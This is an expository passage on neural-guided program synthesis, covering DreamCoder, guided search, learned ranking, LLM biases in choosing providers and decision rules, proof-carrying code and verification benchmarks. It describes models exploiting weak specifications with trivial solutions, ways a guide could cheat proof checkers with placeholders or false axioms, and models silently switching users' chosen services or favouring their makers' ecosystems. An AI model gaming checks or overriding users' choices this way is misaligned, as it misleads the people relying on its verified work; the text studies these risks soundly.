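A system can also keep part of what it learns in a form that people can read. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, divide learning between a *library* of functions written as code and a neural *recognition model*, which serves as the guide. The system repeats a cycle of three phases:

1. **Waking.** The system tries to solve a set of tasks. It generates programs in decreasing order of probability under the network, checks each one, and keeps up to five fitting programs per task.
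2. **Abstraction.** The system rewrites the programs it found to reveal shared pieces, and adds useful pieces to the library as new functions.
3. **Dreaming.** The system trains the network, half on tasks it has solved and half on tasks it makes up by running random programs from the library.

*Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026), which applies the same principle to descriptions of events, writes the quantity that abstraction tries to minimise as

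L(Library) + Σ L(Program_i | Library).

Here L is the length of a description, and the sum runs over the programs that solved tasks. A new function lengthens the library, so it is worth adding only if it shortens the programs by more than it lengthens the library.

Sorting a list shows how the library helps. DreamCoder first learned a function that filters a list, used it to build one that finds the maximum, and used that to build one that finds the nth largest element. A sorting program then took five function calls, and the search found it in under ten minutes. The same program has 32 calls in the original language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would need more than 10^72 years to find it. They treat the difficulty of a search as roughly breadth^depth, where depth is the size of the program and breadth is the number of plausible functions at each choice. The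 library reduces depth but adds to breadth, and the network reduces effective breadth by assigning most functions a low probability.

With a ten-minute limit, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of text-editing problems from a 2017 competition before learning and 79.6% afterwards. This gain combines the effects of the library and the network, so Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021) removed each in turn to separate them. On held-out problems that involved drawing pictures or building towers of blocks, neither reduced system ever solved more than 60%, while the full system solved nearly all.

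How much the network and the learned library each help differs between domains. In the preprint *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024), Bober-Irizar and Banerjee adapted DreamCoder to ARC, the visual puzzles on which Narcissus was also tested. They report that adding the network almost doubled the number of easier puzzles solved in the same time, while the learned library functions added only a few. In another experiment, Ellis and colleagues ran DreamCoder without the network on 20 introductory programming tasks, too few for a network to learn anything useful from. Starting from a few basic list operations and recursion, it solved all 20 and rediscovered standard functions such as map and fold, but it needed about five days on 64 processors.

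DreamCoder's design limits how much the guide can affect the result. The network sets the order of the search, but DreamCoder keeps the fitting programs that are most probable in the library's current language, which broadly means the shortest. The network could not affect this choice if the search covered every program, but each search has a time limit, and only the programs it finds can be ranked.

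The network also influences the library over time. The system builds new functions from the programs it found while awake, and which programs it finds depends partly on the network. New functions change which programs are short, and therefore which ones the system keeps. They also change the invented tasks the network trains on next. Ellis and colleagues found that systems with a network ended up with deeper libraries, in which more functions build on earlier ones. The deeper libraries helped performance, but the network's influence on them means the selection rule is no longer independent of the guide. People can read every function in the library and still not be able to tell which functions it would contain if the network had learned something else.

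Some of the network's preferences are harmless. When Ellis and colleagues trained versions of the network on programs that add zeros and ones, some runs learned to group additions to the right and others to the left, depending on the random starting weights. The sums are the same either way. A more damaging preference appeared in a simpler version of the network, which scored each symbol without using its context. It learned never to write a zero, when it should have learned only that adding zero is pointless. With that guide, the search would effectively never find a program that needs a zero for some other purpose. The version they adopted uses the surrounding function to score each symbol, and it learned to avoid zeros only in additions.

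### Programs that no checker sees

*Neural Guided Constraint Logic Programming for Program Synthesis* (Zhang, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2018) compares a guided search with a network that writes whole programs. The guided search uses miniKanren, a logic programming system that keeps a list of partial programs and the conditions each must still meet. A neural network scores these conditions, and the search extends the partial program with the best score. On 100 test problems with a limit of 200 steps, miniKanren's default search solved 27%, a hand-tuned version 82% and the best guided version 99%.

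The default search is complete, given enough time and memory. The guided search always extends the highest-scoring candidate, so it may never reach the others. It loses completeness but finds many more programs within the time limit. This is worthwhile for most users, but they can no longer take a failed search as evidence that no program fits.

RobustFill was the network that generated whole programs. Zhang and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of RobustFill's k highest-ranked programs was correct. It solved 56% of the problems with k = 1, 94% with k = 10 and 100% with k = 1000. For many problems, then, a system that checked only the first proposal would have missed a correct program further down the list.

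A longer list of candidate programs helped much less on problems larger than those in training. When the task was to repeat a symbol N times, RobustFill with k = 5000 managed only up to N = 3, while the best guided searches managed at least 20. On a task that moves the last element of a list to the front, RobustFill failed at every list length, and the guided searches handled lists of five or six elements. A guided search can combine familiar steps into a program that the network would be very unlikely to write in one go. RobustFill is a small network by present standards, so its results are weak evidence of how a current language model distributes probability across programs. A large model can propose a far wider range of programs, as the Miller–Rabin test in Singhal and colleagues' experiment shows.

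The sampling formula also applies to large models. The checker tests only the programs the model proposes, however capable the model is, and if q is zero for a program, no number of draws will produce it. A model could have a very low q for a program because nothing like it appeared in training or because somebody trained the model to avoid it, and a log of proposals would look the same in both cases. An exhaustive search that finds nothing proves that no program in the searched space meets the specification, but a thousand failed proposals do not prove this, because the right program may not have been among them.

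Some systems combine the two methods. Narcissus, for example, can search beyond the programs its language model wrote, but it tries the least similar candidates last and may run out of time before reaching them.

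## How the guide chooses among programs that all fit

A search that finds every fitting program still has to return one of them. In the list task, all three fitting programs are readable and pass the checker, but a user who enters [5, 9] gets 5, 9 or 2, depending only on the selection rule. When that rule relies on the guide, the number of different behaviours among the fitting programs determines how much the guide can influence the result.

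### How much a choice can convey

If M programs fit the examples and no two behave alike, choosing one conveys at most log₂ M bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Three programs fit in the list task, so the limit is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The guide may have billions of weights, but the behaviour of the program it returns for that task's pair of examples can reflect at most about 1.6 bits of the information in those weights.

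The choice conveys the full 1.6 bits only if the three programs are equally likely. With the guide from the sampling example, a system that returns its first fitting sample would return MAXIMUM, HEAD and COUNT (>0) with probabilities of about 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01. The average information in the choice is then −Σ p log₂ p, or about 1.0 bit.

The bound applies only to behaviour, so a guide that writes whole programs could convey more through comments or variable names. If the system can also return no program, that is a fourth outcome and the limit rises to 2 bits. The bound also doesn't measure harm, since one bit is enough to choose between a safe program and a dangerous one. A small M is useful mainly because a reviewer can look at every alternative.

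For ordinary software, M is usually far too large for that. Suppose a program approves or rejects applications based on ten yes-or-no facts. There are 2^10 = 1,024 kinds of applicant, so a test suite that covers 100 of them leaves 924 untested. The program could approve or reject each of those, so 2^924 different behaviours fit the tests, and the choice among them can convey up to 924 bits.

A narrow language lowers the limit. It is at most 21 bits for DeepCoder's set of about 2 million three-call programs, whatever the specification, but up to 7,000 bits for a 1,000-character program in a 128-character alphabet.

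### Learned ranking in spreadsheet tools

Underdetermination is a practical problem for tools such as FlashFill, because users rarely give more than a few examples. *Neural-Guided Deductive Search for Real-Time Program Synthesis from Examples* (Vijayakumar, Batra and colleagues, 2018) reports that a language like FlashFill's can contain up to 10^20 programs that fit one to three examples. Choosing one of them conveys at most about 66 bits of information, and probably much less because many of the programs behave alike.

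One example shortens "Yann LeCunn" to "Y LeCunn", "Hugo Larochelle" to "H Larochelle" and "Tara Sainath" to "T Sainath". One program that fits takes the first letter of the first name. Another takes the fourth letter from the end of the first name, which fits because all three first names have four letters. Given "Yoshua Bengio", the first program returns "Y Bengio" and the second returns "s Bengio".

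A person can see at once which of those is wrong, but some cases are less clear. If "alice liddell" becomes "al" and "bob ong" becomes "bo", the user may want the first two letters or the initials. Both readings fit the examples equally well, but for "carol smith" the first gives "ca" and the second gives "cs".

These tools decide such cases with a *ranking function*, which scores how well a program is likely to work on new data. It bases the score on the program and some inputs, which can include spreadsheet rows for which the user has given no output. FlashFill's ranking function favours programs that are simple and leave few outputs empty, and marks down those with overly specific text patterns. People can read and dispute criteria like these. In PROSE, the Microsoft framework on which Vijayakumar and colleagues built their system, developers usually learn the ranking function from customers'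 tasks, so the scores depend on what earlier users wanted.

Neural-guided deductive search adds a network that predicts these scores before the search has found any programs. PROSE works backwards from the output. To produce "Y.L" from "Yann", for example, it can join two pieces of text, and it works out what each piece would have to be. Every program it builds this way fits the example, but most of the branches it explores lead to programs that rank poorly. For each branch, the network takes the example and the grammar rule that opens the branch, and estimates the score of the best program inside. The search starts with the branch that has the highest predicted score. It goes on to the next only if that branch's predicted score is higher than the score of the worst program it has already found.

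Vijayakumar and colleagues collected 375 real text-editing tasks and used 65% for training. They recorded every decision PROSE made on those tasks, which gave them about 400,000 training examples. On 73 test tasks, they counted a task as solved only if the program was right on all the held-out inputs, usually about nine. The table compares their system with PROSE alone, PROSE guided by DeepCoder's network, and RobustFill. Speed is relative to PROSE and measured only on tasks that took PROSE at least half a second.

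| System | Examples | Tasks solved | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 1 | 67.1% | 1.00 |
| Neural-guided deductive search | 1 | 68.5% | 1.67 |
| PROSE with DeepCoder's network | 1 | 35.8% | 1.82 |
| PROSE with DeepCoder's network | 3 | 62.9% | 1.42 |
| RobustFill | 1 | 24.5% | 0.25 |
| RobustFill | 3 | 56.4% | 0.30 |

PROSE and the neural-guided version build only programs that fit the example. Such a program always exists, because one that prints the desired output as a fixed string fits any single example. So for about a third of the tasks, the chosen program fit the example but did not work on the other inputs. For some of these tasks, the language may have contained no correct program, in which case no ranking could have helped.

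DeepCoder's network did poorly when given one example, which shows how much a guide can change the outcome even when the ranking function stays the same. The network's predictions removed branches that contained correct programs, so the ranking function never scored them. The network was trained on randomly generated programs, which differ from the ones customers need.

The purpose-built network does much better, but it also hides programs, because it leads the search to skip about half of the branches. In one task the user wanted the first number from a list of map coordinates. The network scored joining pieces of text much higher than extracting one piece, apparently because the output contained punctuation. The search explored only the joining branch and returned a program that copied characters from fixed positions, which fitted the example but failed on similar lists. Vijayakumar and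 colleagues note that after such a mistake the user may never find out that a better program exists unless they give another example.

Microsoft Research's blog post *Neural-Guided Deductive Search* describes the new system as matching PROSE's accuracy. The system solved one more of the test tasks than PROSE did. But the researchers had picked this version for its performance on those tasks, and on a separate set of validation tasks it solved 63.8%, compared with 70.2% for PROSE. The network probably reduces accuracy somewhat. Engineers can measure the loss because the full search is still available for comparison, a baseline that most systems built on large language models lack.

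### Preferences for providers, libraries and languages

A language model usually writes programs in a general-purpose language from a short request. Most programs that meet the request differ in ways the user never mentioned, such as which company's service they use. Several research groups have measured what models choose, and they call the regularities preferences or biases without implying that the models have motives.

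In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested seven models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their 30 scenarios covered jobs such as speech recognition and sending email, and for each they listed at least five services that could do the job. One type of prompt described a task and asked for Python code that used "open-source services" to do it, but didn't name any service.

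They measured how unevenly a model chose among providers with the Gini index. If n providers appear in a model's programs and x_i is the number of uses of provider i, ordered from least to most used, the index is

Σ (2i − n − 1) x_i / (n Σ x_i).

The index is 0 when all providers are used equally. If one of five providers gets 96 uses out of 100 and the others get one each, the index is 0.76. The median across models and scenarios was 0.80. For speech recognition, 98.6% of DeepSeek-V2.5's programs used Google's service, which the researchers describe as paid, although the prompt asked for open-source services.

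Popularity explains only part of this. Amazon had 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft had 23%, but in the cloud-hosting scenario over 30% of the generated programs used Amazon and only 2% used Microsoft. Market share is a rough stand-in for how often a service appears in training data, which the researchers could not inspect.

Models also sometimes replaced services that users had already chosen. When a prompt contained code and asked for a change such as debugging or translation into Java, models switched to another provider in 2% of cases on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 3.9%. In the researchers' user study, 87% of participants did not directly notice the switch.

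Asking a model to answer fairly and objectively did not reduce either tendency. Telling it to keep the named service reduced the average rate of switching from about 30% to 10% on a set of prompts chosen to include many known switches. That instruction makes the provider part of the specification, whereas a request for fairness leaves the model to decide what is fair.

These results leave open whether models favour their own makers. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten models whose makers own or are closely tied to a cloud business, and three models without such ties. For each of 20 scenarios, they took the share of a model's programs that used its maker's ecosystem and subtracted that ecosystem's share of the three independent models' programs, to correct for its general popularity.

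Six of the ten models favoured their maker's ecosystem by a statistically significant margin. The effect grew when the models worked as agents, using tools over several steps to write a ten-file project. The table gives the three largest effects, in percentage points above the independent models.

| Model | Single request | Agent writing a project |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +18.8 | +39.2 |
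| Nova Pro (Amazon) | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +7.9 | +18.2 |

Showing the models documented alternatives from several providers did not consistently reduce the effect. Early choices also tended to recur. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file it wrote, it also used Google in later files with unrelated jobs about 90% of the time. This could reflect a steady preference for Google. That explanation fits Qwen 3.6 Plus less well, because it chose the ecosystem of its maker, Alibaba, for the first file only 4.5% of the time, but when it did, it used the same ecosystem in later files 78% of the time.

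Catal and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of intent or of a particular mechanism inside the models. A company's own example code in the training data could produce the same pattern as deliberate promotion. Either cause has the same effect on a user who has to pay for the service or migrate away from it later.

Models show similar regularities in their choice of libraries and languages. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave eight models 525 Python tasks that did not name the library to use. The models used NumPy, a library for numerical work, in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. The prompt told them to use an external library, which could have inflated this number, but the researchers saw similar preferences with other wordings.

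They also asked each model 100 times for the initial code of each of five projects for which Python is a poor choice, mostly because it is slow. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 model-project pairs, and no answer used Rust, a fast language designed to prevent memory errors. Seven of the eight models mostly chose Python for a trading platform that had to respond with minimal delay. These models are now old, and a widely used language has advantages, such as code that more people can read and maintain.

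Twist and colleagues then prompted each model to recommend languages for the same projects. The top recommendation matched the model's most-used language in only 7 of the 40 combinations. People therefore can't find out what a guide will choose by asking it, and have to run it many times and count its choices.

### Social bias in generated decision code

The choice among programs that all fit matters more when the program makes decisions about people. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation* (2023) gives an early example, in which GPT-4 wrote a function to assess employability that treated candidates aged 30 to 50 as more likely to be employed.

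*Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such rules are. In each of its 343 tasks, the model receives a list of personal attributes and a neutral description of a decision, and writes a function to make that decision. One task is to select people suitable to be journalists. A simple version lists the person's gender and religion (five options each), and their degree subject and communication skills (two options each). That makes 100 kinds of person and 2^100 possible yes-or-no rules. A rule that uses only subject and skills can distinguish four kinds of person, which leaves 2^4 = 16 possible rules. One model's rule, which was not among those 16, selected journalism graduates unless they were transgender.

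To detect such rules, the researchers collected five programs per task from each of four models. They ran each program on people who were identical except for one sensitive attribute, and counted the program as biased if the results differed.

| Model | Biased programs | Biased by race | Biased by gender | Racial group most often favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.6% | 19.4% | 20.9% | Black |
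| codechat-bison (Google) | 40.1% | 10.4% | 14.7% | White |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.3% | 4.3% | 5.3% | Hispanic and Asian |
| CodeLlama 70B | 28.3% | 7.8% | 10.9% | Asian |

The overall rates are higher than those for race and gender because they also include attributes such as education, employment status and age. These are often legitimate factors in real decisions, so the rates depend partly on what the benchmark's designers considered irrelevant to each task. All four models received the same tasks, so the tasks alone cannot explain why one model's programs tended to favour Black people and another's White people. The researchers attribute this to differences in training, which they could not examine.

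The rates also changed with *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a language model concentrates on its most probable tokens. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.2 raised CodeLlama's rate of biased programs from 28.5% to 65.2%, but lowered codechat-bison's from 40.1% to 19.4%. An engineer who lowers the temperature to get more consistent code could therefore more than double the number of biased programs without knowing it.

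Two studies disagree about whether reasoning before writing code helps. Rabbi and colleagues found that adding the words "Let's think step by step. Consider the condition carefully to ensure fairness" raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 60.6% to 72.7% and codechat-bison's from 40.1% to 55.5%, but made little difference to the other two models. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning lowered the average rate across nine models from 64% to 40% on tasks from *FairCoder* (2025), a benchmark in which models write functions that score job candidates, college applicants or patients.

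The studies differ in too many ways to say which result is typical. Sun and colleagues included an unbiased function in their prompts as an example to follow, and did not mention fairness. They detected bias by analysing the code, and counted a program as biased if it added or subtracted different numbers of points for different groups. The improvement varied widely between models, and a measure of code quality fell from 0.72 to 0.59.

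Sun and colleagues also compared the models' written reasoning with the code that followed. Biased reasoning often led to biased code, but unbiased reasoning sometimes did too. An auditor would have to check the program itself to catch those cases.

### Why some preference is unavoidable

Defenders of guided synthesis can point out that any system that learns from examples, neural or not, must prefer some fitting programs to others. In the example with ten yes-or-no facts, exactly half of the 2^924 fitting rules approve any given applicant the tests do not cover. A system that treated all these rules as equally plausible could do no better than chance on that applicant, however many other applicants the tests covered.

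A *prior* states such a preference as a probability P for each program, assigned before the system sees any examples. It leads to a more general version of the bound that Singhal and colleagues use for short programs. Given m random examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, every program that fits them all has an error rate of at most

(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / m.

If the prior spreads its probability evenly over the 10^20 strings of 20 symbols and δ is 0.05, it takes about 490 examples to keep the error below 10%. A prior that gives the right program a probability of 0.01 needs only 76. The formula requires a prior fixed in advance, but a language model's prior isn't fixed in advance when the examples are in its prompt. Singhal and colleagues therefore select programs by their error on held-out data.

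The prior also makes the search practical, and training a network directly does not avoid the difficulty. Singhal and colleagues consider rules that depend on whether the number of ones in k chosen positions of a string is odd or even. With 100 positions, of which 20 matter, there are about 5 × 10^20 such rules. A search over short programs needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the logarithm of that number, about 69 in base 2, but could take impractically long. For networks trained by small, limited-precision adjustments to their weights, they prove that the number of examples must grow with the square root of the number of rules, about 2 × 10^10. In their experiments, transformers trained from scratch and fine-tuned language models often fitted the training data but did not generalise reliably, whereas LLM-PV often recovered the exact rule.

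Systems without a neural network also favor some programs over others. When a rule returns the shortest program that fits, the result depends on which functions the language's designers included. In DeepCoder's language, computing the length of a list takes the function COUNT and the argument (>0), while HEAD and MAXIMUM are single functions. If the rule counts arguments as well as functions, it will never choose the length when all three fit. But anyone can read this rule, predict its effect and object to it, whereas users of a language model learn about its preferences mostly from experiments like those above.

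The defence shows that a system needs some preference, but not that it needs a language model's particular preferences. Singhal and colleagues' model learned the Miller–Rabin test in training and needed it to solve the prime-number task. Models also appear to have learned in training to use Google for speech recognition, a tendency that does not help them learn from few examples.

More examples can override the guide's preference only if the programs in question give different outputs on them. In the list task, adding [5, 9] → 9 leaves only MAXIMUM, whichever program the guide favoured. Tests can reveal that a hiring rule depends on gender if they include applicants who differ only in gender. But if two cloud services store and return a file equally well, no test of the output will distinguish the programs that use them, so the choice will depend on the guide's preference however many tests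 the user adds.

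## What proofs and tests guarantee, whoever proposed the program

A test example only rules out programs that fail on that input, while a proof can cover every possible input. The proof is equally valid whether the program came from a person, an honest network or a malicious one.

### Proof-carrying code

*Proof-carrying code* is software that comes with a formal proof that it meets a given specification. Tegmark and Omohundro trace the idea to George Necula's 1998 thesis and say its early uses involved basic properties such as type safety, which means that a program never treats one kind of data as another. The technique lets a computer run code from a stranger. The recipient sets the rules, and the stranger sends a program with a proof that it obeys them. The recipient's computer works out from the program's text which statements must be true for the program to comply, then checks that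 the proof establishes them.

Checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding it took great ingenuity, because each step must follow from earlier steps by one of a small number of fixed rules. The checker can therefore be short enough for experts to examine line by line. In proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), every proof must pass a small checker of this kind, called the *kernel*. Other tools, such as Dafny, leave most of the proof to an automatic solver, which saves users work but requires them to trust a much larger program.

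Suppose a guide writes a program to add up a list of n numbers, which are at positions 0 to n − 1. The program sets a total and a position i to 0. While i < n, it adds the number at position i to the total and increases i by 1. A proof could establish three properties of this program.

| Property | Statement to prove | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | The program never reads outside the list | i starts at 0 and only increases, and the program reads only while i < n |
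| Resource limit | The loop runs exactly n times | n − i starts at n and falls by 1 each time, and the loop ends when it reaches 0 |
| Functional correctness | The program returns the sum | Before each pass, the total is the sum of the first i numbers, and i = n at the end |

If the guide had written i ≤ n, by mistake or deliberately, the program would read one position past the end of the list. The statement about memory safety would then be false, so the guide could not find a valid proof of it. However, the first two properties do not make a program useful, since a program that ignores the list and returns 0 is also memory-safe and fast.

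Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the idea to hardware, with chips that run only code that comes with a proof. Their paper sets out a research programme, not a working system. Much of it depends on the claim that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. This is true if the logic is consistent and the checker has no errors, but a proof protects people only if the theorem covers whatever could harm them.

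### Verified control policies

Two research groups applied the same division of labour to control, where a program must choose actions moment by moment. Reinforcement learning can train a neural network to do this by trial and error, but it is hard to prove anything about a large network. Both groups therefore used the trained network to guide the construction of a program and then verified the program.

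Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched a domain-specific language for a program whose actions stayed close to the network's. They used automatic tools to prove that the program's steering and acceleration stay within fixed bounds for every sensor reading in a stated range. The proof holds regardless of what the network learned, but it does not guarantee that the car stays on the track, which also depends on the car and the road.

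In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama turned networks into decision trees, programs made of yes-or-no questions about the current situation. Each tree learned to imitate its network, with most weight on the situations in which a wrong action would do the most harm. They proved that one tree never loses a simplified version of the game Pong, and that another is stable when balancing a pole on a moving cart. The trees performed as well as the networks. Both proofs assume equations for how the ball or the pole moves, so the second does not cover a real cart that behaves differently.

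### How often AI-written code passes a proof checker

Such a guarantee is useful only if guides can produce programs with proofs. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models formal specifications and asked for a program and a proof that it met the specification. For most tasks, a model had five attempts and received the verifier's error messages after each failure.

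| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% | 82% |
| Verus (for Rust programs) | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 18% | 27% |

The three sets of tasks overlap only partly, so the language explains only part of the difference. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Lean's rate was low because models had been trained much more on mathematical proofs in Lean than on proofs about code. Models do better when they are given the program and only have to supply what the verifier needs to confirm it. On an older set of such tasks in Dafny, the best model's success rate rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025.

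*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a general-purpose coding agent that reads each error from Coq and revises its proof until the kernel accepts it. The agent proved every statement it was given, including those from a library where earlier language-model provers had proved barely one in eight. The researchers supplied the statements, so the result measures only the agent's ability to write proofs.

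Proving used to be much harder than programming on Verina, a set of 189 Lean tasks. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks but produced a complete proof for only 4.9%. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports raising scores on the same benchmark from 15% to 55% with a small computing budget, although its figure also counts disproofs.

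Code with loops or with several processes running at once remains difficult to verify. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) reports on 2,727 annotated functions that three models produced for VeriFast, a verifier for C. The tool verified 31.4% of them, but only about 12% of those with either feature. A failed proof in any of these experiments is weak evidence against the program, which may be correct even if the model could not prove it.

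### Assumptions behind a proof

If a system's checks are lax, a guide that cannot prove the required statement may still get something else accepted. It could postpone part of the proof with a placeholder, such as *sorry* in Lean or *Admitted* in Coq, or replace the condition it has to prove with "true", which every program satisfies. Bursuc and colleagues therefore prevented the models from editing specifications and rejected answers that contained known tricks. They then inspected a small random sample of the successful answers by hand and found no further cheating. The Coq agent's software similarly rejects proofs that use *Admitted* or omit one of the target statements.

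An honest proof also depends on assumptions. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, built formal specifications and proofs for 500 real issues in open-source Python projects. One issue concerned a plotting library that cut off parts of histograms because it calculated the edges of the plot from a simplified set of points. The specification describes the correct box around the plot in two conditions: every point lies inside it, and each side touches at least one point. (With only the first condition, a program that always returned an enormous box would pass.)

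The proof for this issue concerns a program in Lean, but the library runs Python. It also assumes an *axiom*, a statement accepted without proof, about a function that the fix calls but does not change. The axiom states that this function returns all the points in their original order when it is set to keep them all. Someone who relies on the proof has to trust:

- the proof checker and the logic it implements;
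- the axioms about code that nobody verified;
- the match between the verified program and the one that runs;
- the compiler, operating system and hardware;
- the specification as a description of what people want.

Ma and colleagues supported the second and third of these with tests. They tried to refute each axiom with random inputs and compared the verified program with the repository's code on at least 100,000 inputs. For two of their three verifiers, the comparison used a Python translation written by a language model, which they call the weakest link in the guarantee. Verified operating systems and compilers also rest on assumptions, but people usually choose those assumptions. A guide that writes the axioms can make a wrong program provable by including a false axiom.

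### Proofs that guarantee too little

A sorting specification can have the same kind of gap as the insertion specification that let a program discard the old list. If it requires only that the output be sorted, a program that always returns the empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

The missing condition is that the output must be a *permutation* of the input, meaning that it contains the same numbers, each the same number of times. With this condition added, only one output is correct for each input, so every program that passes returns the same sorted list, whichever one the guide chooses. The guide can still choose a slow program, because the specification does not limit running time.

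*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a less obvious case. The program must sort the elements at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, and leave the others where they are. Given [5, 6, 3, 4], it should return [4, 6, 3, 5]. The specification requires that the output be a permutation of the input, that the other positions not change, and that the chosen positions be in order. Without the first condition, a program could return [0, 6, 3, 0] and still satisfy the specification. A reviewer could easily overlook the omission, since the two remaining conditions seem to describe the task completely.

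Bursuc and colleagues found such gaps when they inspected a sample of successful answers. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. The models often took advantage of weak specifications by giving trivial solutions, which the researchers did not count as cheating because the solutions met the specifications as written. A high success rate can therefore result from weak specifications. GPT-5 solved 38% of a separate group of Lean tasks that the researchers had set aside because their specifications were weak, compared with 18% of the others, although the two groups may also have differed in difficulty.

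### Specifications written by the guide

Writing a formal specification takes expertise, so developers may be tempted to leave it to the language model that guides the synthesis. The model would then influence both the program and the specification used to check it. If it wrote a specification that was easy to satisfy, almost any program would pass, and a valid proof would show only that the program and the model's specification agree.

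Yang and colleagues asked six models to write specifications for 164 short programming problems. They used a language model to try to prove that each specification accepted the correct outputs for a large set of test inputs. They also checked each specification against ten wrong outputs, produced by making small changes to a correct program. A specification failed if the prover could show that it accepted any of these. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28% of the problems and the worst on 1%. Most of the failures may reflect the difficulty of the proofs rather than flaws in the specifications, because even for specifications that experts had written and reviewed, the best prover established all the correct cases for only 30% of the problems.

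Ma and colleagues separated the two difficulties more clearly. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 their benchmark's 500 issues under several conditions and used tests hidden from the model to count how many it fixed. The figures in the last two rows cover three verification tools.

| Condition | Issues fixed |
|---|---|
| No specification | 85.0% |
| Told which functions and files to change | 88.2% |
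| Writes its own specification and verifies against it | 83.8–85.6% |
| Receives a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

A correct specification helped considerably, only partly because it revealed where the fix belonged. Specifications that models wrote for themselves made almost no difference. The models that wrote the correct specifications could see the known fix and its tests, so the experiment measures how much a correct specification helps but does not show how to get one for an unsolved problem.

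The researchers had three language-model auditors examine specifications that the model wrote without help, and only 56% passed. The most common defect, in 42.5% of cases, was that the specification constrained some of the functions involved in the fix but not others. A reviewer who checks a specification line by line is likely to miss this error, because the functions it does cover are usually described correctly.

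Requiring the model to verify its program against its own specification barely changed the success rate. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that formal specifications are better than structured descriptions in ordinary language. But weak specifications could also explain the small change, since they reject few programs. In the experiment where the model wrote its own specifications, about half of those for successfully fixed issues failed the audit. These figures are estimates because the auditors are also models.

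People can test a specification before they rely on it. Ma and colleagues ran the original faulty code against each of their specifications to confirm that it failed. They also made small changes to the correct program and required most of the altered versions to fail. Finally, they had auditors try to write wrong programs that would pass. In the sorting example, a single test of the program that returns an empty list would reveal the gap. These checks catch omissions that someone thinks to look for, but no proof can establish that a specification matches an intention that exists only in people's heads or in ordinary language.

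Tests have the same weakness, often to a greater degree. Opus 4.8 attempted 500 issues without a specification, and its fixes passed every original test on 85.0% of them. Auditors then wrote extra tests to find inputs on which its fixes behaved differently from the known ones, and the success rate fell to 58.2%. About 32% of the fixes that had passed every original test failed the extra ones.

### The held-out bound

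Many tasks have no formal specification. Nobody can define spam in formal logic, for example, but people can label emails as spam or not. The best evidence for a program is then its error rate on held-out data, which supports a statistical guarantee that also holds whoever proposed the program.

Let n be the number of held-out examples, drawn independently from the same source as the inputs the program will meet in use. Take a program that the guide proposed without sight of these examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the probability that its measured and true error rates differ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). With k such programs, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most k times as large. Setting 2ke^(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives

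ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured error of every candidate, including the one the system returns, is within ε of its true error. For δ = 0.05, the margins are as follows.

| Candidates (k) | ε for n = 100 | ε for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.023 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.30 | 0.030 |

The formula contains nothing about the guide, so the guide's size, training and reasons for its proposals make no difference, as long as it has not seen the held-out examples during the search or in its training data. The number of candidates matters little because it appears only inside the logarithm. A thousand candidates need about three times as many held-out examples as one for the same margin.

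### LLM-PV

LLM-PV, Singhal and colleagues' system, meets this condition because it hides the held-out scores from the language model. In the main experiments, the model received 100 labelled examples and proposed up to five programs, and another 100 examples served as the held-out data. The researchers then measured LLM-PV's accuracy on 10,000 fresh examples.

The 13 tasks had yes-or-no answers, and the answer was yes for half of the examples in each, so guessing scores about 50%. The strongest guide was GPT-5 with tools, which let it write and run code while it worked. The table compares it with GPT-5 without tools, and with GPT-5 when it had tools but answered each question directly instead of writing a program.

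| Task (input length 100) | LLM-PV, no tools | LLM-PV, with tools | Direct answers, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all the bits | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Parity of ten unknown positions | 50.4% | 100% | 79% |
| Brackets of two kinds correctly nested | 79.9% | 100% | 59% |
| Whether a number is prime | 52.9% | 100% | 62% |
| Whether a number plus 47 is prime | 64.0% | 80.6% | 56% |
| Parity after the SHA-256 hash function | 50.2% | 50.1% | 46% |

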